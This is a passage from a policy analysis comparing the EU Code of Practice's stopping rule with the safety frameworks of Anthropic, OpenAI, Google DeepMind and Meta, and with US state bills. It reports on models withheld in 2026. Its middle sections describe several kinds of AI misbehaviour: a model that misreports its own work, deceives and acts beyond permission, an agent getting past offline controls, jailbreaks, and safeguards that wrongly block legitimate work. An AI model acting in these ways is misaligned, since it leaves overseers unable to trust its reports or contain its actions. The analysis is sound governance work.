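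Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes Anthropic's recent measures as first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time". He rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. According to WPXI, he also wants a law that would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless safety improves as well. Such a law would be close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February but would bind every company, so Anthropic's main objection seems to be to pausing alone.

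### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's published policy, the Preparedness Framework (last revised in April 2025), has a clearer rule for stopping. It covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is higher than the Code's, because the Code's systemic risks can also include threats to fundamental rights and smaller disasters.

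OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability. A model at the High level must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while a model at the Critical level must have them during development (The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*). If OpenAI hasn't worked out which safeguards would be adequate for the Critical level, the Framework requires it to "halt further development". Unlike Anthropic's current commitments to delay, this rule doesn't depend on whether OpenAI is ahead of its competitors.

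At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation, but management makes the final decision. The Code similarly leaves the decision to the company.

The Framework allows OpenAI to "adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, as *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed and conclude that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

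These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI can lower its standard only if a competitor releases a dangerous product with worse protections, and then only to a limited extent. Anthropic's commitment to delay can end altogether once Anthropic no longer has a significant lead.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the Framework, most of which dates from 2023, because models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the April 2025 version when it classed Astra as its first Critical model in cybersecurity (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). By early December, there was no sign that it had published a replacement.

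A company is most tempted to decide that its old threshold was too cautious when it is under pressure to release a model, so it is awkward to rewrite the rules just as they first become a serious constraint. OpenAI's new version might well be stricter, since the company announced the rewrite alongside stronger monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives some idea of where companies' promises may be heading. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to practical use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. It also says it pauses training or withholds models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI learned from the Hugging Face breach not to rely on sandboxes alone, so it monitors all internal deployments in which models use tools.

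The review before internal use improves on the April 2025 rules for High models, which required safeguards only before deployment. It also fits Measure 4.2, which covers a signatory's own use of a model. But the November post describes OpenAI's current practice and doesn't commit the company to continuing it. For example, it says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions, but not when it must.

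Anthropic ended its promise to pause in February, but a company can still pause without one when it thinks the danger or the publicity is bad enough. Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed or paused some of their work later in the year, including a two-week pause in OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). The headline of Transformer's article about Anthropic's change, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was therefore wrong as a prediction.

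### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without adequate mitigations. Before releasing a model that has reached one of these levels, Google reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is low enough. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the 2025 version extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

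An internal governance body decides whether the safety case is good enough, so the company again makes its own decision. As with the decision in Measure 4.2, the company has to make a positive case for going ahead. But the reviews come before release or large-scale use, so they are less suited to stopping a training run.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 stated in unusually plain terms that Meta would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold, and would not release one that reached its high threshold, until it had reduced the risk. But a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the catastrophes on Meta's list.

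The word "uniquely" can have much the same effect as a competitor clause. If a rival's model already lets people carry out the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the attack and keep developing the model. Companies that have signed the Code, which Meta hasn't, couldn't easily use that argument, because the Code's risk tiers depend on what their own models can do.

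### Changing or breaking a promise

The policies also differ from the Code in who can change them and what happens if a company ignores them. The table compares the Code with the two published policies that have the most explicit rules on competitors.

| | The Code | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a stop | The company hasn't determined that the risks are acceptable, or can foresee that they soon won't be | A highly capable model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close competitors have strong safeguards | A High or Critical model without adequate safeguards |
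| What stops | Development, supply and use | Development and deployment | Deployment at the High level, and development too at the Critical level |
| Who decides | The company | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management |
| Effect of competitors | Measure 4.2 mentions none | Can end the commitment to delay | Can lower the required safeguards |
| Who can change the rule | Not the company, though it can change its own criteria if it gives reasons | The board, after consulting the Trust | OpenAI |
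| What follows a breach, apart from state law | Evidence for a case under Article 55 | An internal investigation and perhaps a public notice | No outside penalty |

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the later changes were small, and some made the policy stricter, such as an April change that gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Readers still have to check the policy's date as well as its wording to know what Anthropic has promised.

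Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously and commissions an outside review about once a year. The review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes", so reviewers could find that the company completed every step without judging whether it should have released a model.

Anthropic had earlier changed its own rules after finding that it had broken them. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days late under a rule that required them every three months. It had also failed to design some tests to show the sixfold safety buffer that its policy required. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed buffer.

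Anthropic gave sensible reasons for both changes. The frequent deadlines had left less time to improve its methods, and the tests weren't accurate enough to establish a precise buffer. It also deserves credit for disclosing the problems. But a company can change its own rule after breaking it, whereas under the Code it has to answer to a regulator. A signatory can also rewrite its criteria, but it has to explain the change to the AI Office, and it can't rewrite Measure 4.2.

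### Separate documents for the EU

Anthropic doesn't rely on its Responsible Scaling Policy alone to meet its legal obligations. The policy says that where regulatory requirements "exceed or differ from" what it covers, Anthropic will deal with them "through separate documents". It mentions California's AI safety law as an example but doesn't name a document for the EU.

Anthropic's policy would be incomplete as a Framework under the Code. Its table of capability thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. Signatories must define risk tiers for both, so if Anthropic is following the Code, it must have set those tiers somewhere else.

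OpenAI probably also needs to supplement its public Framework to comply with the Code. In the Framework, OpenAI classes autonomous replication and the evasion of safeguards as "Research Categories", which don't yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Under the Code, both are relevant to loss of control, for which every signatory must have measurable risk tiers. It isn't clear whether OpenAI keeps a separate document for the EU or supplements the Framework in some other way.

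A company could use one document to cover the requirements of both the Code and California's law. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) does this, with a key that shows what comes from each. The draft states that a company will go ahead with development, release or use only when it considers the corresponding risk acceptable, which is nearly the same rule as Measure 4.2.

A single document is easier for employees to follow, and the public can compare it with what the company does. Separate documents let a company keep its own policy short and focused on the risks it considers most serious, which is the reason Anthropic gives. They also let the company promise more to the AI Office than it wants to promise everyone else.

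The disadvantage is that the public may get only a summary of a company's Framework, or nothing at all, while the AI Office gets the full document. When Anthropic dropped its pledge in February 2026, readers could compare the old and new versions of its public policy line by line, but they couldn't tell from them whether the company's criteria for the EU had changed.

Separate documents could also lead a company to make different decisions in different markets. Suppose a company finds a model's cyber risk unacceptable under its EU Framework, but its public policy has no cyber threshold. It could withhold the model from Europe and release it in the United States without breaking its public policy. If one document covered all markets, the company would have to explain why it accepted a risk in the United States that it had found unacceptable in Europe.

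### Whether a signatory can weaken its policy and still meet the Code

A signatory can weaken its public policy without breaching the Code, as long as the policy isn't also its Framework. Measure 4.2 doesn't require a company to make the same promises to the public as it makes to the Commission. Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 therefore doesn't show that it broke the Code. As a signatory, Anthropic is still bound by Measure 4.2 and must hold back a model whose risks it can't judge acceptable, even if a careless competitor is about to overtake it.

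If the signatory weakens the Framework itself, the result depends largely on its reasons. Anthropic gave a fairly good reason for one of its own earlier changes. In May 2025, it decided that its main security standard didn't have to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skills to steal a model. It explained that the biological threat it was worried about involved many people using an unprotected model, which was more likely to result from a trick for getting around the safeguards than from theft.

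This argument is debatable, and the Code separately expects signatories to protect their models against insiders. But it concerns how the harm would happen, so the AI Office could examine it and ask for evidence. The claim that competitors are less careful has no bearing on how dangerous the company's own model is.

A competitor clause could work in two ways in a Framework. The first is as an exception to the duty to stop, as in Anthropic's promise to delay only while it has a lead. A signatory that found a risk unacceptable and went ahead because a rival was catching up would break Measure 4.2, which has no such exception. A company can't create one by writing it into its own Framework.

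The second way is through a change to the acceptance criteria, which is closer to OpenAI's clause. In the earlier invented example, the provider required its safeguards to block at least 95% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack, but they later blocked only 88%. Suppose a rival now releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 70%. The provider announces that it is lowering its own requirement to 85%. Its model then passes, and the provider is still more careful than its rival.

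The provider could rely on the marginal-risk argument that attackers will use the rival's model anyway. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase would strengthen its case. But the provider previously told the AI Office that anything below 95% was unacceptable. Its safeguards haven't improved since, and the world has become more dangerous. The AI Office has also said it will accept marginal-risk arguments only in exceptional circumstances.

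Measure 4.2 requires the provider to restrict or withdraw the model until, at least in its own assessment, it has justified the new criterion and shown that the risk is acceptable under it. The provider's case for going ahead would almost certainly fail if the risk were loss of control.

A Framework can also make allowances for competition in less obvious ways. Under the August 2025 version of METR's example framework, which METR doesn't present as ideal, a developer should avoid greatly scaling up designs whose reasoning humans can't monitor. But the developer may use them "if necessary for competitiveness", provided it discloses their capabilities and risks and develops other ways to monitor them. This exception could still be compatible with the Code, because it replaces one safeguard with another, but the new monitoring would have to make the risk acceptable, since disclosing a risk doesn't.

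Anthropic and the Code also treat a model's benefits differently. In its Risk Reports, Anthropic explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its own contribution is relatively small. Measure 4.1 gives signatories little basis for using a model's benefits to justify its risks. If Anthropic published a report saying that a model's benefits justified a serious risk, the AI Office could ask how the model had passed under the Code.

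This gives companies an unfortunate incentive to be less candid in public, since what they say can be used as evidence against them. Anthropic could answer that "significant" doesn't mean "unacceptable", and it would often be right. But it would have to explain the difference in its Model Report, and the two documents would have to be consistent.

The Code also weakens Anthropic's argument for dropping its promise, which was that it would be pausing alone. In the EU, most of its main competitors have made the same commitment under Measure 4.2, and Article 55 binds the others too. A company that holds back a model in Europe can therefore expect its competitors to face a similar test.

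How reassuring this is depends on enforcement, because each company still writes its own criteria. If the AI Office lets one company adopt a lenient threshold, the others will have a commercial reason to ask for the same. Companies would then face the same collective action problem when setting their acceptance criteria, even without a competitor clause.

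## Models withheld or restricted in 2026

Two signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI, withheld or restricted some of their most capable models in 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) describes Measure 4.2 as the basis for "go/no-go decisions", but the companies mostly chose partial releases, giving a model to a few customers or releasing it to everyone without its most dangerous functions. In their main statements, they cited the danger of cyberattacks and their own safety standards but did not mention the Code.

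### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to offer it to the public. In testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the skills that make the model useful to defenders could also speed up attacks if it were broadly available.

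Anthropic instead supplied the model to partners in a programme to secure important software, on terms that restrict its use to cybersecurity. The launch partners listed in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reports another 40 organisations, which mainly work on critical software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more in June.

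This is very close to the staged access that the Code suggests in Measure 5.1. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* makes the same comparison. In the terms of Measure 4.2, Anthropic restricted the model's supply.

In June, after the public had waited about two months for a model of this class, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 did not have those safeguards, and only trusted partners could use it. The arrangement was still in place in late November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, and only vetted organisations get Mythos 5.2.

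Anthropic restricted access, built safeguards, tested them and then released a protected version, which is roughly the order of steps in Measure 4.2. But those steps apply when a company can't conclude that a risk is acceptable or expects it to become unacceptable soon, and Anthropic reported neither. It concluded that catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research "remain low". That conclusion didn't cover cyberattacks, which were the main reason for the restriction.

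Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". In its account of the release decision, it names no other rule that required the restriction and does not mention the Code or the AI Office.

Anthropic had also spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment before letting staff use an early version widely, because it feared damage to its own infrastructure. It had not done this for any earlier model. The Code suggests user access as a possible trigger point for this kind of check. Anthropic later found oversights in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities. The Code calls for a wider safety margin after such a discovery, which is easier to provide in a restricted release than in a general one.

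Ordinary users could not get the model, in the EU or elsewhere. The EU's authorities waited longer for access than American and British ones. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, but they then spent months negotiating its type and scope. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September but would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

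US policy seems to explain much of the delay. According to StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*, Anthropic needed the US administration's approval, and the administration had at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. Measure 4.2 would not have prevented ENISA from getting access to the model.

It is unclear whether Anthropic owed the AI Office a Model Report in April. It owed one if it supplied Mythos to even one partner in the EU as part of its business. The system card names Anthropic Ireland as the provider of the company's models in the European Economic Area, but this describes its models in general, not Mythos specifically. The report's due date is also uncertain. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that Anthropic published its risk analysis later than its own policy required,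 and questions when the launch partners first got access. If a partner in the EU had the model before 7 April, the Model Report was due earlier.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

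OpenAI released Astra two days later. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access at once to a limited set of organisations, and over the coming days to all ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users and through the API. It restricted use of the model for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It gave no date for ending this restriction.

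OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after the first warning. The company wrote that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks, but did not say when it would otherwise have released it.

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took the unusual step of delaying development. It paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it improved the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra until 28 August, when it had put new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in September. These delays fit Measure 4.2 well, but OpenAI's own Framework also requires safeguards during development at the Critical level.

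Before the release, OpenAI again applied its Preparedness Framework and concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Measure 4.2 also requires a positive finding before a company proceeds. *Path to Astra*, the post in which OpenAI explained the decision, doesn't mention the Code, the AI Office or the EU.

A finding under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can't replace one under the Code, because OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is higher than the Code's threshold for systemic risk. A series of attacks that cost European hospitals €5 billion would fall far below OpenAI's threshold but could easily be a systemic risk under the Code. OpenAI therefore needed a separate justification in its Model Report, and the public can't tell whether that justification added anything to the Preparedness Framework finding.

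The published test results don't show whether the safeguards were good enough, because OpenAI's post gave no minimum score for release. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of the requests for cyber assistance that it should refuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, and refusals are only one of several layers of protection.

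OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it instead of solving its assigned task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of these tests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach their targets through software those targets rely on (Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*). The institute ran its tests entirely in simulation, and the two sets of tests measured different things, so both results may be right. But OpenAI had treated Astra's alignment as its main safeguard, and under the Code a result like the institute's could give it reason to reconsider its decision.

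A new product could also have reopened the decision. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such agents have more chances to do harm than a chatbot that only responds to questions. If dots materially change how people use Astra, the Code requires a new assessment before OpenAI offers them. OpenAI says dots use "existing model and agent capabilities", which may be its argument that they don't materially change how the model is used.

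OpenAI doesn't seem to have treated EU users differently. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing Astra about a week after its release and already had access to an earlier OpenAI cybersecurity model in May. For users everywhere, Astra's safeguards could mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

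### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The new version was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

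Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. It had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and a model trained to keep going may well be worse at stopping to ask. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI abandoned the release for all users, including those in the EU. This matches the simplest step in the Code, which is keeping a model off the market. In the remarks the press quoted, Jain referred to OpenAI's own bar and did not mention the Code, the AI Office or a level in the Preparedness Framework.

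OpenAI may not have found the risk unacceptable in the Code's sense. Deception and exceeding instructions are relevant to loss of control, but they also make for a bad product. A business won't pay for an accounting agent that makes payments without permission and denies it, even if the agent could never cause a large-scale disaster. Jain said OpenAI has an especially high bar for models it gives to users, so the model's risk could have been acceptable under Measure 4.2 even if the model didn't meet OpenAI's own standard for release.

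If the risk was unacceptable, Measure 4.2 would have required OpenAI to stop using the model for anything except safety work, as well as cancel its release. OpenAI did halt some internal work that month, for a different reason. On 20 September, an agent in training got past the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about another two and a half hours to stop the run. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it had added more precautions. According to Mint, the agent wasn't running on GPT-6.1 Astra.

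Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare* reported that OpenAI gave no new release date for GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying ChatGPT users and through the API. It rated the new model Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up the development of new AI. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first public model to be rated High in AI self-improvement (InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026)).

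Whether the release of GPT-6.2 ended the hold on GPT-6.1 depends on whether both versions come from the same large pre-training run. If they do, the Commission treats them as one model. OpenAI would then have withheld the model, changed it and released it within about two months, and the Code would have required a new assessment before that release. If GPT-6.2 comes from a new run, GPT-6.1 is still withheld. InfoCity reports wider monitoring and tighter filters for dangerous requests. Monitoring might catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but the filters wouldn't do much about a model that misreports its own work.

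### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In the clearest example of a model withdrawn after release, Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on 12 June 2026, days after launching them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the US Commerce Department forced the shutdown using export controls, which are unrelated to the Code. The order barred access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Anthropic concluded that it had to switch off the models for everyone.

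The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. Because Anthropic hosted the models, it could withdraw and recall them in one step. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day (notice reproduced in Willison, 2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Anthropic at first restored Mythos 5 only for a set of US organisations.

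EU and American users both lost access to the models, although the US order was aimed at foreigners. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order an escalation in the US government's use of export controls to restrict foreigners' access to advanced AI.

Anthropic didn't think the risk was unacceptable. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government seemed to be worried about a jailbreak of Fable 5. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique, which exposed a few minor, known software flaws. It objected to "recalling a commercial model" over such a narrow finding and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

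Under the Code, a company should respond to evidence of a jailbreak by checking whether its justification still holds. Anthropic's point that the flaws were minor addresses this well. Anthropic also argued that other public models could find the same flaws, and that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on sale. Those arguments would be less persuasive to the AI Office because they rely on marginal risk.

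Anthropic also wrote that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that bypasses the safeguards very broadly. This poses a difficulty under Measure 4.2 because the measure also applies to foreseeable risks. The company sought to make such jailbreaks very difficult to find and to monitor use closely enough to shut down attacks quickly. That may be sufficient, but only if the monitoring works fast, so the safety margin has to allow for the time between a successful jailbreak and Anthropic's response.

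### Whether the Code caused these decisions

A company can act as Measure 4.2 requires for its own reasons, the most obvious being security. Even without the Code, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would have wanted criminals to use its new model against hospitals or banks. Both companies also depend on operating systems and browsers like the ones their models could break into.

Commercial motives are possible too. According to the Mondaq article, until recently companies typically restricted access for commercial reasons, selling their most advanced models to selected clients as premium products. Anthropic does earn money from the restricted Mythos 5.2, which costs vetted customers $8 per million input tokens (the small chunks of text a model reads) and $40 per million output tokens. But OpenAI charges the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, which ordinary subscribers can use, so Anthropic doesn't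 seem to be charging extra for exclusivity. Early access may still have strengthened its relationships with large customers.

Reputation probably mattered most in OpenAI's decision to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the decision followed a summer of incidents with OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had just backed calls for slower development. Releasing a model more deceptive than its predecessor a few weeks later would have been embarrassing.

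The timing of the decisions is weak evidence of whether the EU rules influenced them. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview four months before the Commission could fine anyone, although Anthropic's legal obligations already applied. OpenAI published its first warning about Astra five days after the Commission's powers began, but it had reached its conclusion the night before, from evaluations over the previous few days.

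Neither company imposed an EU-only restriction, which would have been good evidence that European rules caused it. But a worldwide restriction is only weak evidence against the Code's influence, because cyberattacks cross borders and one version of a product is simpler to run. The companies' silence is also weak evidence, because they have little to gain from telling American customers that a European code delayed their products, and their reports to the AI Office are confidential.

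There is some evidence that the Code affected how Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. The company had outside groups test the model for cyber risks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These are the same four risks that every signatory must assess. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for manipulation, and Anthropic doesn't list manipulation among the risks covered by its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's AI safety law.

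The compliance framework might also connect the Code to the restriction. Unlike the Responsible Scaling Policy, it has capability tiers for cyberattacks. The system card quotes the framework's definition of systemic risk, which includes harms such as more than 50 deaths in one incident or $1 billion in damage. The definition refers to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", the same phrase the European Commission uses. If Anthropic also uses the cyberattack tiers for the EU, a general release of Mythos Preview might have failed the company's own criteria, but Anthropic hasn't said so.

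On this evidence, the Code probably influenced what Anthropic tested but had little effect on its decision to restrict the model. There is no public sign that the Code influenced OpenAI's two decisions. Company records could change this assessment.

| Decision | Most useful document | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview restricted | The cyber tiers Anthropic was using for the EU before April 2026 | Whether a general release would have failed them |
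| GPT-6 Astra delayed and restricted | The Model Report, with the internal drafts of its justification | Whether OpenAI applied separate criteria for the EU or reused its finding under the Preparedness Framework |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | OpenAI's records of its key risk decisions | Whether it found a systemic risk unacceptable or only thought the product wasn't good enough, and whether staff kept using the model |
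| Fable 5 suspended | Anthropic's internal assessment of the jailbreak | Whether it would have restricted the model without the US order |

The dates of these documents would matter as much as their contents. If Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners before anyone compared the model with the EU criteria, the comparison can't have caused the restriction. The strongest evidence that the Code influenced the decision would be a record showing that managers wanted a general release and gave it up because the model failed those criteria.

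The AI Office could also check who made each decision. The European Commission notes that a company's Framework must describe who holds which responsibilities for risk. If the people named there weren't consulted until after the decision, the company was probably following some other process.

The AI Office can request these records, but the public is unlikely to see them. They might also show that a company had several reasons for its decision, each sufficient on its own. If Anthropic would have restricted Mythos Preview without the Code because of the danger of cyberattacks, the Code did not change its decision, even if Anthropic applied it correctly.

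## US state bills that would have prohibited deployment

Under the Code, a company judges its own model by criteria it has written. Bills in California and New York would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of mass death or enormous damage, and courts rather than developers would have decided what was unreasonable. California's governor vetoed that state's bill. New York's governor signed the other only after legislators agreed to remove the ban.

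### California's SB 1047

California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* passed both houses of the legislature in late August 2024. It applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train and whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount of computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Section 22603(c) would have barred a developer from making such a model available for commercial or public use if there was an unreasonable risk that it would "cause or materially enable a critical harm". In that case, the developer also could not have used the model, except for training, "reasonable evaluation" or complying with the law.

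The ban therefore clearly covered internal use, while it is disputed whether the Code does. The ban would have applied as soon as staff started using a dangerous unreleased model to write ordinary software, but it did not apply to training. The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 happened during an evaluation, so OpenAI could have relied on the exception. A court would then have had to decide whether an evaluation with such weak isolation was "reasonable".

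The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a human; and
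- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill didn't define "mass casualties", and the last category was open-ended. This would have let a court deal with an unforeseen disaster but also made the ban harder to predict.

Harm from information didn't count if an ordinary person could reasonably find that information somewhere other than a covered model. A developer could have argued that its model only repeated a chemistry textbook, but not that a rival's covered model would give the same answer. The Code leaves room for the second argument.

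SB 1047 would also have required developers, before they started training a model, to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy or modified version of the model under the developer's control. Companies running large computing clusters would have needed a similar shutdown capability for customers training such models.

The bill would have required each developer to describe in its own safety protocol when it would use this switch, taking into account whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The first draft of the Code similarly let each company write its own conditions for stopping. But the California bill would also have required the company to have the means of stopping, while the final Code doesn't require even a fallback plan. The requirement would have achieved little for openly released models, because developers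 don't control copies that other people have downloaded.

The state's attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked the court for an injunction, which could have taken the model off the market before anyone was hurt. Fines would have been available only if the violation had caused harm or was an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. If that computing power had cost $500 million, the maximum would have been $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a repeat.

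### The veto

Gavin Newsom, California's governor, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how their capabilities are developing.

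Newsom didn't mention the "unreasonable risk" test. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted enforceable consequences for bad actors. The veto is therefore poor evidence that he found the ban itself unacceptable.

His objection about basic functions applies better to the rest of the bill than to the ban. A developer would have needed a safety protocol and, from 2026, annual audits even for a large model that people used only to draft emails, but the ban would have applied only if the model posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. His point about smaller models supports a law that covers more models rather than one with weaker requirements.

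The California Chamber of Commerce welcomed the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied in a press release that nobody can enforce companies' voluntary promises, which "rarely work out well for the public". Companies' later record on their promises to pause gives his view some support, though several companies held back models in 2026 without a law of this kind.

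### New York's one-sentence ban

New York's legislature passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, on 12 June 2025. Section 1421(2) would have prohibited large developers from deploying any frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". As in California, deployment included the developer's own use of the model, with exceptions for training, development, evaluation and legal compliance.

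A critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" in a way that would be a serious crime if a human did it.

Unlike SB 1047, the RAISE Act had no separate category for cyberattacks. If criminals had directed a model step by step in an attack on hospitals, the damage wouldn't have counted as critical harm, however large. This would have been a serious gap in 2026, when the danger of cyberattacks was the main reason companies gave for restricting their models.

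Legislators had also narrowed the bill shortly before passing it. In an earlier version, which the New York State Senate printed on 3 June, a developer's activities counted as causing another person's attack if they made it "substantially easier or more likely". By 9 June, the bill required the developer's activities to be a "substantial factor" in the harm, and the attacker's conduct to be both reasonably preventable and reasonably foreseeable "as a probable consequence" of those activities.

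The word "probable" could have made a large difference. Suppose a developer believed there was a 1% chance that someone would use its model to build a biological weapon. Few people would call that risk reasonable, but the developer would have had a good argument that a consequence with a 1% chance of happening isn't probable. A court might have read the word more loosely.

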